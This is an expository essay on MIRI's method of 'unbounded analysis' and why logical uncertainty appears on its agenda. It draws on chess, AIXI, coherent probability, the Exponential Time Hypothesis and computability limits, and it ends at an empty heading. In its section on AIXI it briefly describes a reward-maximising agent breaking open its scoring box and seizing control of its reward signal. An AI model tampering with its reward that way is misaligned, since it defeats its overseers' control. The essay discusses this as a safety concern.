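# Unbounded analysis and logical uncertainty: how a method that assumes unlimited computing power came to study a problem of limited reasoners

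## The research method and the puzzle it raises

Unbounded analysis is a way of studying a problem by asking what program would solve it if computing power were unlimited. In the mid-2010s, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, used it to choose which problems to work on first in AI alignment, the effort to build smarter-than-human systems that reliably pursue beneficial goals. Two members of its staff, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, wrote its research agenda of 2014–15. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes six topics, ranging from world-models and decision theory to specifying human values. One of the six is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. When the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave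 MIRI $500,000, it described the agenda as the institute's primary research focus up to that point and declared "strong reservations" about the research.

Logical uncertainty is an odd thing to find on such a list. A reasoner that could compute everything would, it seems, have none.

### Chess in principle and in practice

MIRI's standard illustration of the method is chess. In the 1830s Johann Maelzel exhibited the Automaton Chess-Player, a cabinet built by Baron Kempelen that appeared to play by clockwork. In *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836), Poe correctly concluded that a man was hidden inside. He based this partly on the order in which he saw Maelzel open the doors and drawers, and partly on an argument meant to apply to any machine. In algebra, Poe reasoned, the data determine the first step and each step determines the next, so a mechanism such as Charles Babbage's calculating machine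 can follow the sequence to its end. In chess, he argued, no move follows necessarily from the one before, and even if the automaton's own moves were determined, its opponent's free choices would keep interrupting them. Poe thought the point could be proved by "a mathematical demonstration, a priori".

The reply came from the mathematician Claude Shannon. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, noted that Torres y Quevedo had built a device in 1914 that played king and rook against king and forced checkmate however its human opponent moved. That was already awkward for Poe, though an explicit set of rules covers so simple an ending. For the whole game Shannon described a general procedure:

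- List every legal move in the present position, then every reply to each, and so on to the end of every possible game. All of these games do end, because a rule declares a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.
- Mark each ending as a win, a draw or a loss for White.
- Work backwards. Where White is to move, give the position the value of White's best continuation; where Black is to move, give it the value of the continuation that is worst for White.

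When the values reach the present position, they show whether it is won, drawn or lost, and which moves preserve that result. The tree accounts for the opponent's free will, which Poe took for the obstacle, by including a branch for each move the opponent could make.

Shannon's procedure is an unbounded solution, which means it is fully specified and solves the problem but needs far more computing power than any real machine has. Shannon estimated that a typical chess position offers about thirty legal moves, so one move and one reply give roughly 10³ possibilities, and a game of forty moves gives 10¹²⁰ variations. A machine that checked one variation every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

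Having said so, Shannon set perfect chess aside and gave most of his paper to a machine that plays merely well. It looks a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches with a rough formula: nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight, one for a pawn, and small corrections for such things as mobility and weak pawns. Looking one move and one reply ahead, White chooses the move Mᵢ that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

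min over j of f(MᵢⱼMᵢP)

Here P is the present position, Mᵢⱼ is a possible reply by Black to the move Mᵢ, and f is the rough score of the resulting position. The rule cuts the exhaustive search short and uses an estimate in place of the game's true result. The practical procedure therefore takes its structure from the impractical one. But the impractical procedure could not provide a good f or show which branches a machine with little time should ignore.

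Strong practical chess programs took decades to develop. Belle, a chess computer built by Ken Thompson and Joe Condon, won the world computer championship in 1980 and in 1983 became the first machine to reach a recognised master rating, according to *Can We Solve Chess One Day* (2010). Deep Blue beat the human world champion in 1997, forty-seven years after Shannon's paper. MIRI does not dispute that an unbounded solution can leave this much work undone. It argues that a programmer in Poe's position, who has no notion of a game tree and doubts that a machine could play at all, could not sensibly start on a practical chess program.

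Chess is an easy example. Shannon chose it partly because the allowed moves and the goal are sharply defined. The player is also outside the board, and nothing on the board has to compute anything.

### A computer the size of Jupiter

Soares turned the lesson of chess into a rule for choosing problems. In the summer of 2015, soon after he became MIRI's executive director, MIRI (2015) published his essay *MIRI's Approach*. He proposed asking what researchers would "still be unable to solve, even if the challenge were far simpler". His example of a simpler challenge was alignment with "lots of computing power and very simple goals". He then applied three filters to the problems this question identified. They must be tractable, so that mathematical work on them can begin now; uncrowded, so that ordinary AI research is unlikely to solve them anyway; and critical, so that people can't safely hand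 them to a machine without solving them first. Soares thought the filters were uncontroversial, but he expected people to dispute that the initial question would identify problems whose solutions matter for AI systems of any design.

He wrote of "lots of" computing power, of a computer the size of Jupiter, and at one point of "an arbitrarily large computer", where the copy of *MIRI's Approach* on the discussion site LessWrong mentions Jupiter again instead. Each phrase describes finite computing power, and some computations are too large even for a computer the size of Jupiter.

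In one thought experiment, a Jupiter-sized computer runs Python and has access to the internet and to several robotic factories and laboratories. The task is to make the universe contain as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. The computer can get the carbon in any way. Soares held that in 2015 nobody knew what program it should run, and that the computer's speed was not the obstacle.

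Some problems do have an unbounded solution. Suppose an indestructible box displays pictures and questions about them, then scores the answers. Given enough computing power, a known program would learn to do extremely well. It is essentially a cut-down version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's specification of an ideal reward-maximising agent and the field's usual model of an unbounded solution. The agent and its environment take turns, with the agent outputting an action and the environment returning an observation and a reward. AIXI treats every possible program as a hypothesis about what is producing the observations. It discards programs whose output disagrees with the record so far and weights the rest by simplicity, giving a program ℓ bits long a weight proportional to 2^−ℓ. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will keep choosing actions in this way. No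 computer can run AIXI itself. The cut-down version Soares had in mind limits the complexity of the hypotheses.

AIXI stands outside its environment and exchanges only actions, observations and rewards with it, so the box has to be indestructible. If the agent could damage the box, the highest-scoring plan would very likely be to break it open and alter it to always give the maximum score. AIXI also treats each hypothesis as opaque. It runs a program to see what observations and scores come out, but never examines what the program represents internally.

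The diamond-maker fails because its goal is opaque, meaning that it receives no score for how much diamond exists. The agent would have to find the carbon atoms and the bonds between them in its own model of the world, and count. It would also have to keep counting correctly after the model changed, for instance from describing atoms to describing protons, neutrons and electrons. Giving a supervisor a reward button to press whenever the agent does something useful for making diamond would be much easier to program, Soares granted, because the programmers can single out the reward signal by hand, but it would not produce an agent that pursues diamond itself. Soares and Fallenstein expected agents that excel at maximising such a signal to find clever ways of seizing control of it.

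Based on such cases, Soares roughly divided the open problems in AI into two kinds. The first kind could be solved by brute force on a big enough computer, so the remaining work is to find a practical method. He put computer vision, language processing and all of reinforcement learning in this group, and regarded deep learning as a powerful tool for it. MIRI meant to work on the second kind, which nobody knows how to solve even by brute force, such as the diamond-maker.

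### Three claims that cannot all be true

More computing power plainly does not help with the diamond problem, but it seems just as plain that it would help with logical uncertainty. A reasoner is logically uncertain about a question when what it knows settles the answer but it has not worked the answer out. For example, the rules of chess settle whether White can force a win from the opening position, but a player who knows every rule may still not know whether White can.

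Shannon imagined a chess game between two players with unlimited intellects. Mr. A and Mr. B sit down, draw for colours and look over the pieces for a moment. Then one of them resigns, or they agree to a draw, because both already know how the game would end.

Applied to MIRI's agenda, this gives a puzzle. Each of the following claims has something behind it, and they cannot all be true:

1. The method selects only problems that would remain with unlimited computing power.
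2. Logical uncertainty would not remain with unlimited computing power.
3. The method selected logical uncertainty.

If the method selects only problems that unlimited computing power would leave unsolved, and it selected logical uncertainty, then logical uncertainty would remain unsolved even with unlimited computing power, which contradicts Claim 2.

Claim 1 is somewhat stricter than anything Soares wrote, but it is a fair short statement of the practice. He described plentiful computing power as one way to simplify the challenge, and he wrote of very large computers, not unlimited ones. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) explained that in most cases MIRI chose its directions by imagining the design of an aligned AI "with a Jupiter-sized computer" and focusing on the obstacles that nobody knew how to overcome even in principle.

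Shannon's two players support claim 2, and so does the agenda's own description of the topic. Soares and Fallenstein defined logical uncertainty as "the study of reliable reasoning with bounded deductive capabilities". If those capabilities are unbounded, there seems to be nothing left to study.

The evidence for claim 3 is Soares's own account. He wrote that the agenda contains open problems "identified using this method", and near the end of *MIRI’s Approach* he listed how one would ideally handle logical uncertainty among the questions that MIRI focuses on. He compared this question to the ones that Andrey Kolmogorov had answered about empirical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which world one is in, and that Hutter had answered about maximising reward.

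Neither Soares nor his critics argued in terms of these three claims, but their positions are easy to sort by them. MIRI rejects claim 2. Soares and Fallenstein held that an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it reasons about, inherently faces logical uncertainty. On this view, a bigger computer does not remove the problem, because the world the agent has to predict includes computations larger than the agent.

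The critics accept claim 2 and reject claim 1. They consider logical uncertainty a problem of limited resources, and they conclude from its presence on the list that the method does not select problems in the way its description suggests. One outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) partly took this view, treating the assignment of probabilities to computations as a case of modelling a decision-maker with bounded resources.

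One could also give up claim 3, and the documents offer some support for doing so. The agenda's criteria for choosing topics are that they be tractable, uncrowded, focused on alignment, and unsafe to delegate to machines, with no mention of computing power. An earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein, in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, already had a section on logical uncertainty. The topic may therefore have been chosen for some other reason, with Soares's essay supplying the rationale afterwards. But MIRI has not given up claim 3, and doing so would be hard to reconcile with what Soares wrote in 2015. The agenda also tells the story of Poe and Shannon and draws the same lesson from it, so the method probably predates the essay that named it.

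## Logical uncertainty, and why unlimited computing would seem to remove it

According to Claim 2, logical uncertainty would disappear if computing power were unlimited. Testing this claim requires separating logical uncertainty from ordinary ignorance about the world, which no amount of computing removes.

### Two ways of not knowing where the ball comes out

Soares and Fallenstein distinguish empirical from logical uncertainty using a black box with one input chute and two output chutes. Inside is a Rube Goldberg machine, an absurdly complicated contraption that takes a ball from the input chute and eventually drops it into one of the output chutes. An observer who doesn't know which of several machines is in the box has empirical uncertainty about where the ball will come out, and looking inside would reduce it. A second observer has the complete blueprint but hasn't had time to trace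 the ball's path. His uncertainty is logical, because the blueprint already determines where the ball will come out.

Standard probability theory describes only the first observer. It assumes that reasoners are logically omniscient, meaning that they know every logical consequence of their beliefs, so anyone with the blueprint would know the exit. The assumption is easy to miss because it is part of Bayes' rule for learning from evidence. The entry on the subject at the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, notes that applying the rule requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and that finding this probability requires knowing what the hypothesis implies.

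Suppose the box contains machine A or machine B with equal probability, and that A always sends the ball left and B always sends it right. A logically omniscient observer who sees the ball come out on the left concludes that the box contains A. An observer who has both blueprints but hasn't worked out what either machine does may give "left" a probability of 1/2 under each hypothesis. When she sees the ball come out on the left and applies Bayes' rule, her probability for each machine stays at 1/2, even though the observation was enough to identify the machine.

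Software raises the same difficulty. In MIRI's 2016 announcement *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, Soares imagined an agent choosing between two sorting methods, quicksort and mergesort, for a particular dataset. The agent knows that quicksort is usually faster. It could run both to compare them, but that would use up the time it was trying to save. Soares added that the name "logical uncertainty" is mainly historical. MIRI cares about what programs will do, and logic happens to be a precise way to state such questions. In Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, one can write a sentence that is true exactly when the machine drops the ball into a given chute. The second observer's uncertainty then becomes a probability for that sentence.

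### Why coherence implies omniscience

The usual account of how to assign probabilities to sentences goes back to the logician Haim Gaifman's work in 1964. It starts from theories, meaning sets of sentences, that are complete and consistent. A theory is complete if, for every sentence φ, it contains either φ or its negation ¬φ, and consistent if no contradiction follows from it. Such a theory is like an answer sheet that gives a yes or no, without contradiction, to every question that can be stated in the language.

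A coherent assignment is a probability distribution over these answer sheets. The probability of φ, written P(φ), is the total weight of the sheets that answer yes to φ. Someone who is certain of PA's axioms puts all the weight on sheets that include them, and a great deal follows from that:

1. Suppose that φ has a proof from PA's axioms.
2. Take any answer sheet in the distribution. Because it is complete, it contains φ or ¬φ.
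3. If it contained ¬φ, it would be inconsistent, since it also contains the axioms, and the proof leads from them to φ. So it contains φ.
4. The same holds for every sheet, so the sheets that contain φ have a total weight of 1, and P(φ) = 1. By the same argument, any sentence that PA refutes has probability 0.
5. Now suppose that a program halts with output x. Its run is a finite series of steps, each fixed by the one before. A record of the run, translated into arithmetic, is a proof that the program outputs x. By step 4 that sentence has probability 1, and a sentence that gives any other output has probability 0.

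If a statement has a proof, its probability must be 1, whether the proof has ten lines or more lines than the galaxy has atoms.

Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, starts from three rules that look more modest. A trivially true sentence has probability 1, equivalent sentences have equal probabilities, and for any two sentences φ and ψ,

P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

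If φ is trivially true, the third rule requires only that the probabilities of ψ and its negation add up to 1, which is hard to object to. The rule about equivalence causes the difficulty, because given the axioms, every provable sentence is equivalent to a trivially true one and so must also have probability 1. To obey this rule, a reasoner has to recognise every equivalence, including those whose shortest proof is too long for anyone to write down.

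Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, describe a coherent assignment as the final state of knowledge that reasoners might reach "if they could think forever". This idea is the core of the case for claim 2. A reasoner with unlimited time could learn the output of a program that halts simply by running it. It could settle any sentence that PA proves or refutes by going through all possible proofs in order of length until one ends in the sentence or its negation. By Soares's test of whether brute force would be enough, logical uncertainty seems to belong with chess rather than the diamond-maker.

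### The 10^100th digit of pi

The standard example is the 10^100th decimal digit of pi. Known programs would eventually compute it, but as far as Yuan knew, nobody had the resources to do this in a reasonable time. Of the ten sentences "the digit is 0" through "the digit is 9", Peano arithmetic proves one and refutes the other nine, so a coherent probability assignment gives that one probability 1 and the rest 0.

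A sensible bounded reasoner, one with limited time and memory for computation, gives each possible digit a probability of about 1/10. Soares bases this figure on the roughly even distribution of the digits of pi seen so far. The reasoner has observed this pattern but has not proved that it continues, and Yuan noted in 2016 that no one had yet proved it. He also stressed that the digit isn't random, and that 1/10 describes only what the reasoner has managed to work out about it.

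These ten probabilities add up to 1, as they should for ten alternatives of which exactly one is true, but they are still incoherent. The computation of the digit is a long chain of statements, each of which implies the next, and under a coherent assignment a statement can never be less probable than one that implies it. The reasoner gives probability 1 to the start of the chain, so the correct digit at the end should also have probability 1, but the reasoner has never gone through the chain and so doesn't know which digit that is.

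Mixing the two standards leads to nonsense, as the Alignment Forum's entry shows with a bet on whether this digit is odd. Either "it is odd" or "it is even" is false, and the bettor gives the false statement a probability of 1/2. In classical logic, a false statement about arithmetic implies everything, including that the bettor will win a billion dollars, so the bet appears to be worth at least $500 million. This calculation combines the probability assigned by someone who cannot compute the digit with the implications found by someone who can follow every argument to the end. A coherent reasoner gives the false statement probability 0, so it adds nothing to the value of the bet. For a bounded reasoner, "it is odd" has no absurd consequences as long as the reasoner hasn't found a contradiction in it.

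Soares and Fallenstein suggest a way to represent that second state of mind. A limited reasoner can spread its probability over answer sheets that look consistent so far, and discard each one when it finds a contradiction. Sheets with the wrong digit of pi then stay in the distribution until the reasoner refutes them.

Such a reasoner has to consider some very strange questions. The essay *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique* describes an observer who looks at a logical formula with many true-or-false variables and cannot tell whether any combination of values makes it true. The observer would still give some probability to the seventeenth variable being true in a combination that works, even if no such combination exists. The essay compares this to working out the probability that a unicorn has blue eyes. With enough computing power, the observer could find out whether a working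 combination exists.

### A reviewer's correction

Soares put the argument too strongly in his 2016 announcement. He wrote that if a classical probability distribution has variables for statements that one could deduce in principle, the axioms of probability "force you" to assign each a probability of 0 or 1. A technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, reviewing *Inductive Coherence* later that year, doubted this. The reviewer wrote that coherent distributions require it, but that the paper itself seemed to cite work that does not require it.

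Soares called this a good point. The axioms of probability apply to events, and they don't specify which sentence belongs to which event. One can set up a distribution with one variable named "φ" and another named "not φ", and make the two uncorrelated. If each is true with probability 1/2, then both are true at once with probability 1/4. This violates no axiom of probability, because the names are only labels. Soares replied that such a distribution is no help in reasoning about logical claims, and that he had meant distributions whose variables stand in the same relations as the sentences they represent.

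The reviewer was right, and the correction clarifies the problem. Omniscience comes from requiring probabilities to respect every logical relation, so a theory of bounded reasoning has to keep some of these relations and give up others. For example, the ten probabilities for the digit of pi respect the fact that exactly one of the ten sentences is true, but not the long proof that shows which one.

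Garrabrant and colleagues discuss an approach by Abram Demski, one of their co-authors, in which an algorithm keeps revising its probabilities and approaches a coherent assignment in the limit. At stage n it must give probability 1 to every theorem with a proof of length n or less. This puts almost no constraint on the probabilities it assigns earlier. The algorithm could give a theorem a probability of 0.001 or 0.9 right up to the moment it finds the proof, and still be coherent in the limit. Such a guarantee is useless for predicting the result of a computation that would take too much computing power to run. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore propose a stricter condition, which was a step towards logical induction, MIRI's later theory of logical uncertainty.

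The objection to Demski's approach supports claim 2. It concerns only how good the algorithm's guesses are before the proof is found. Someone with unlimited computing power could wait for the proof and never need the guesses.

### Seventy per cent for a false hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) mattered far more than a distant digit of pi, because theoretical computer scientists built a large body of work on it. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition requires at least one of three variables, or their negations, to be true. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes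 with Bill Gasarch. ETH is the claim that, for some number c greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). A stronger version, SETH, is roughly the claim that as the conditions get longer, no algorithm does much better than trying every combination.

Experts had opinions about these hypotheses but were not certain of them. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that "we can't be completely confident" in assumptions such as SETH, though he thought a disproof unlikely in the near future. Ryan Williams, a leading researcher in the field, published probability estimates in 2018. Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* reproduces them as 80% for P ≠ NP, 70% for ETH and 25% for SETH. (P ≠ NP says that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the formula's size.) In a passage that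 a Stack Exchange user quoted in 2019, Williams described the values as "nothing too rigorous" and said that the comparison between problems mattered more. Fortnow answered on Computational Complexity (2018) that a 20% chance of P = NP was "nearly 20% too high".

Williams's probabilities are consistent with the logical relations he knew about. SETH implies ETH, and ETH implies P ≠ NP, so ETH must be at least as probable as SETH, and P ≠ NP at least as probable as ETH. He gave SETH 25%, ETH 70% and P ≠ NP 80%.

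In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm and a computer-checked proof that it solves 3-SAT in time 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)), apart from a factor that grows much more slowly. The exponent eventually falls below cn for every fixed c greater than 0, so ETH and SETH are both false. Relative to the axioms used in the proof, the only coherent probability for ETH was always 0, including in 1999 and 2018. But it would be odd to say that Williams had reasoned badly, since neither he nor anyone else knew of such an algorithm.

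The reasons people had for believing ETH show what a bounded reasoner can base a belief on. About two years before the refutation, Gasarch drafted a note calling the hypothesis "widely believed", which he published afterwards in Computational Complexity as *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). One of his reasons was that many people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed, which he said was "not mathematical evidence" but was worth noting. He had a better reason to believe P ≠ NP, because a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, and that seemed too much to hope for. He wished for a comparable theorem in support of ETH but doubted that one was possible. The difference between the two cases resembles the one between Williams's 80% and his 70%.

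Uncertainty about ETH also extended to the results that assumed it. One is a theorem about finding k points that are all linked to one another in a network of n points. If ETH is true, no method for this is much faster than checking every group of k points. Anyone who accepted the theorem and gave ETH a 70% probability had to give the conclusion at least 70%. With ETH refuted, this minimum falls to 0. The theorem still holds, and Fortnow points out that the refutation doesn't make the conclusion false, but anyone who believes it now needs another reason. A reasoner with unlimited computing power wouldn't have needed to assume ETH, because it could have settled the question about networks directly, if the axioms settle it at all.

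Another case is the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of the prime numbers, which Yuan gave as an example of a conjecture that mathematicians consider more or less likely. It is now a theorem. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, refers to Anthropic's proof of a generalised form of it that November. He also reports proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that researchers had long regarded as a warm-up for the main problem. P ≠ NP was still open. Until somebody proves or refutes it, nobody can be sure that the axioms settle it, so it isn't certain that Williams's 80% expresses logical uncertainty in the strict sense.

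### What a tireless prover would still not know

Two other kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse with logical uncertainty, but proving more theorems removes neither. One is a lack of data. A reasoner that hasn't been told which machine is in the box can trace the ball through every possible machine and still not know where the ball will come out. Even AIXI has this uncertainty, since it must wait for its observations to find out which programs fit them.

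Logical uncertainty and uncertainty about the physical world are not as separate as the example of the box suggests. In his 2016 comments on the reviews, Soares described uncertainty about the physical world as logical uncertainty about what the laws of physics entail plus uncertainty about where in the universe one is. On that view, a meteorologist's doubt about tomorrow's rain is partly logical, since even with perfect measurements she couldn't work out everything that follows from them. Unlimited computing power would remove that part of her doubt, but she would still need the measurements.

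The other kind concerns sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Kurt Gödel showed that PA, if it is consistent, leaves some sentences undecided, including one that says PA is consistent. Some complete consistent theories that extend PA contain this sentence and others contain its negation, so a coherent assignment may give it any probability. If it gets 0.9, a reasoner who later accepts that PA is consistent drops the theories that deny it and divides the weights of the others by 0.9 so that they add up to 1 again. Yuan gives this as an example of learning that coherent assignments can represent. They cannot represent a change of mind that comes only from thinking longer.

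Neither such a sentence nor its negation follows from PA, so uncertainty about the sentence isn't uncertainty about what follows from PA. Such uncertainty therefore falls outside logical uncertainty as defined here, and claim 2 still holds. But Soares and Fallenstein included a closely related problem in their research topic. They asked for a satisfactory prior over complete theories, meaning the weights a reasoner gives the answer sheets before it starts work. Proving more theorems doesn't determine these weights. Two reasoners who had proved everything PA proves could still disagree about the undecided sentences because they started from different priors.

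A good prior is hard to specify. Soares explained why the obvious candidate, Solomonoff induction, fails for PA. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits by weighting programs for simplicity, as AIXI does, and each bit can stand for the truth or falsity of a sentence. The method treats PA's infinitely many induction axioms as independent of one another. If each had a probability of 0.9, a hundred of them would all be true with a probability of about 0.00003, and all of them together with probability 0. The reasoner then cannot suppose that PA is true, since that would mean dividing by zero. According to Soares, Demski's proposed prior has the same defect. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a prior with attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Demski proved that no program can approximate it.

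*Inductive Coherence* avoids the division by zero by starting with the axioms of PA. The construction then repeatedly picks a program at random, with short ones more likely, and reads its output as a list of claims about which sentences are true. It adds the claims to the theory if they are consistent with everything accepted so far, and otherwise discards the program. If this process runs forever, it almost surely produces a complete, consistent theory, and the probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in that theory. No program can carry out the process exactly, but Garrabrant and colleagues show how to approximate the resulting probabilities.

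So part of MIRI's topic, the choice of a prior, would remain even for a reasoner who could prove everything provable. But the puzzle arose from another part. The ball in the box, the sorting methods and the digit of pi are all questions about computations that finish, and a big enough computer is all one needs to answer them.

Unlimited computing power may not remove uncertainty about computations that never end. A program could go through all of PA's proofs one by one and halt if it finds a contradiction. If it ever halts, running it for long enough will show this. If PA is consistent, the program runs forever, but running it for any finite time cannot show that it will never halt. A reasoner who could see the whole infinite run at once would then know that PA is consistent, which PA itself cannot prove. Whether unlimited computing power would settle the question therefore depends on whether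 "unlimited" means any finite number of steps or infinitely many.

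## What "unlimited computing power" can mean

The phrase "unlimited computing power" can describe at least four things, and they leave different logical questions open:

- A fixed machine performs some enormous but definite number of steps, such as 10⁵⁰, and then has to answer.
- An untimed machine may run for any finite time before it answers.
- A limit procedure keeps producing guesses. From some point on the guesses are correct and stop changing, but nobody can tell when that point has come.
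- An oracle machine is an ordinary computer that can also consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that says at once whether any ordinary program will ever stop.

### A predictor with 10⁵⁰ steps

A finite machine can still be far too large to exist physically. In *Unphysically large finite computer*, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed that clever engineers might get a googol (10¹⁰⁰) computations out of this universe. Getting 10^(10^100) would require getting around proton decay and the second law of thermodynamics. Shannon's 10¹²⁰ chess variations exceed a googol by a factor of 10²⁰. By this standard, a machine that can run 10⁵⁰ steps is modest, and it makes a convenient example.

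Suppose that a predictor, P, reads the text of any program that prints either "yes" or "no", and says which word the program will print. P always answers within 10⁵⁰ steps. One can then write a program, D, that works as follows:

1. D obtains a copy of its own text.
2. D runs P on that text.
3. D prints "no" if P answers "yes", and "yes" if P answers "no".

No matter how well P is designed, it is wrong about D. Stephen Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem guarantees that programs like D exist, even though step 1 sounds circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* explains that for any computable procedure that works on the text of a program, some program carries out that procedure on its own text.

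D contains P, so step 2 takes at most 10⁵⁰ steps. If copying the text and swapping the answer take another million, D finishes within 10⁵⁰ + 10⁶ steps, which exceeds P's limit by one part in 10⁴⁴. P can't determine D's output by running D, because D's run includes P's entire run, so P would have to finish before it had finished.

P still fails if it gives a probability instead of an answer. D can print "yes" if P gives "yes" a probability below 1/2, and "no" otherwise. P then never gives the word D prints a probability above 1/2.

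D still has a definite output, which a machine with 10⁵¹ steps can find by running D. PA also proves what the output is, so a coherent assignment gives it probability 1. But the same construction, applied to a predictor with 10⁵¹ steps, produces a new program that the larger predictor cannot predict correctly. D is contrived, but a fixed machine also has trouble with ordinary programs that take 10⁶⁰ steps, unless it has a shortcut. The example of D shows that no predictor has a shortcut for every program.

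Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, used this kind of argument to prove the original form of the time hierarchy theorem, which is roughly that a machine with more time can solve more problems. They considered infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, and asked how many steps a machine needs to print the first n digits. Let T(n) be the number of steps allowed. One can list all the sequences that machines can print within this allowance. A new machine then works out the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second, and so on, and prints the opposite digit each time. Its sequence differs from every sequence on the list, so no machine can print it within T(n) steps, and the new machine itself takes longer than that.

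Hartmanis and Stearns proved that an allowance of U(n) steps permits some sequence that T(n) steps do not if T(n)²/U(n) shrinks towards 0 as n grows, provided that a machine can keep count of both allowances as it runs. For example, n⁵ steps are enough to print some sequence that no machine can print in n² steps. T(n) is squared because the new machine has a fixed number of memory tapes and needs extra steps to imitate machines with any number of them. A year later, F. C. Hennie and Stearns found a faster way to imitate them, which replaced T(n)² with T(n) log T(n), so n³ steps are enough in the same example.

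The theorem is about how allowances grow, and it doesn't imply that 10⁵¹ steps are better than 10⁵⁰. Hartmanis and Stearns also proved that multiplying an allowance by a constant adds no new sequences, because a machine can pack several symbols into one square of its tape and do the work of several steps in one. Some predictors limited to 10⁵⁰ steps can be right about D, since a programmer could store the answer about D in one of them. But that predictor would be wrong about the program that runs it and does the opposite of what it predicts. Claim 2 is therefore false for a fixed machine.

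### No deadline

An untimed machine can find D's output by running it for about 10⁵⁰ steps. It can also play perfect chess, find the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi and discover every theorem of PA. This is the meaning of "unlimited computing power" that makes claim 2 look obvious.

It still cannot settle every question about programs, because some programs never stop. Suppose that a program H could always determine, in finite time, whether a given program stops on a given input. We could then write a program G that reads the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. G stops if H outputs "no" and runs forever if H outputs "yes". When G is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, just as D printed the opposite of P's answer, so H is wrong about G. Deciding whether a given program stops on a given input is called the halting problem, and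 Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that it is unsolvable.

A machine with no time limit can confirm that a program stops by running it, but if the program never stops, the machine may run it forever without establishing that. A proof can sometimes show that a program never stops, but no general method can confirm this for every such program. If one existed, alternating between running a program and applying the method would eventually give the answer for any program, which would solve the halting problem. Emil Post stated the general form of this argument in 1944.

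Rice's theorem of 1953, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out, extends this result from stopping to every property that depends only on what a program computes, except properties that all programs have or all lack. For example, no program can decide in general whether a given program adds correctly or whether it returns an output for every input. These limits are relevant here because MIRI's interest in logical uncertainty came from wanting to know what programs will do.

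An untimed machine therefore has no lasting uncertainty about computations that finish (claim 2), but it may remain uncertain about those that don't, such as the search for a contradiction in PA if PA is consistent.

### Guesses that eventually stop changing

Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, asked what happens if a procedure may change its answer any finite number of times and nobody has to be able to tell when it has finished. This makes the halting problem easy. The procedure starts with the answer that a program never stops, runs the program, and changes its answer once if the program stops. If the program searches for a contradiction in PA, the first answer is that the search will never end, which is already correct if PA is consistent.

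A reasoner who relies on a limit procedure will end up with the right answer, but "we are never sure that we have the correct answer", as Putnam put it. The procedure's guarantee is only asymptotic, which means it covers what happens eventually but not what happens by any particular finite time.

Even these procedures cannot answer some questions. Suppose that one of them, L, takes a program that prints digits forever and makes a series of guesses about whether it prints infinitely many zeros. A program can obtain its own text, as D did, and run L on that text. It prints a 1 each time L guesses "infinitely many" and a 0 each time L guesses "finitely many". If L settles on "infinitely many", the program prints no more zeros, and if L settles on "finitely many", the program prints zeros forever. L therefore either settles on the wrong answer or never settles.

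Putnam found exactly which questions limit procedures can answer. They are the questions for which both "yes" and "no" can be put in the form "there is a number a such that, for every number b, a and b pass a certain test". A computer must be able to carry out the test, and the tests for "yes" and "no" may differ. Putnam pointed out that an oracle machine can answer exactly the same questions. Logicians now usually credit this correspondence to Joseph Shoenfield and call it the Limit Lemma. *On the arithmetical complexity of models* (2025) uses the lemma alongside a modernised version of one of Putnam's arguments.

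The correspondence is surprising because a limit procedure needs only an ordinary computer, while a halting oracle is impossible to build. To imitate an oracle machine, an ordinary computer can replace each of the oracle's answers with a guess. On its t-th attempt, it runs each program the oracle machine queries for t steps, and guesses that any program still running will never stop. An oracle machine makes only finitely many queries before it answers, so after enough attempts all the guesses it depends on are right, and so is the final answer. In the other direction, an oracle machine can run a limit procedure and, after each guess, use the oracle to check whether a search for a later change of guess would ever stop. If it wouldn't, the guess is final.

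So both can reach the same answers, but only the oracle machine can detect when it has reached one. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes this as the highest level that an ordinary computer can approach. Anything above it requires a halting oracle.

### Oracles for oracles

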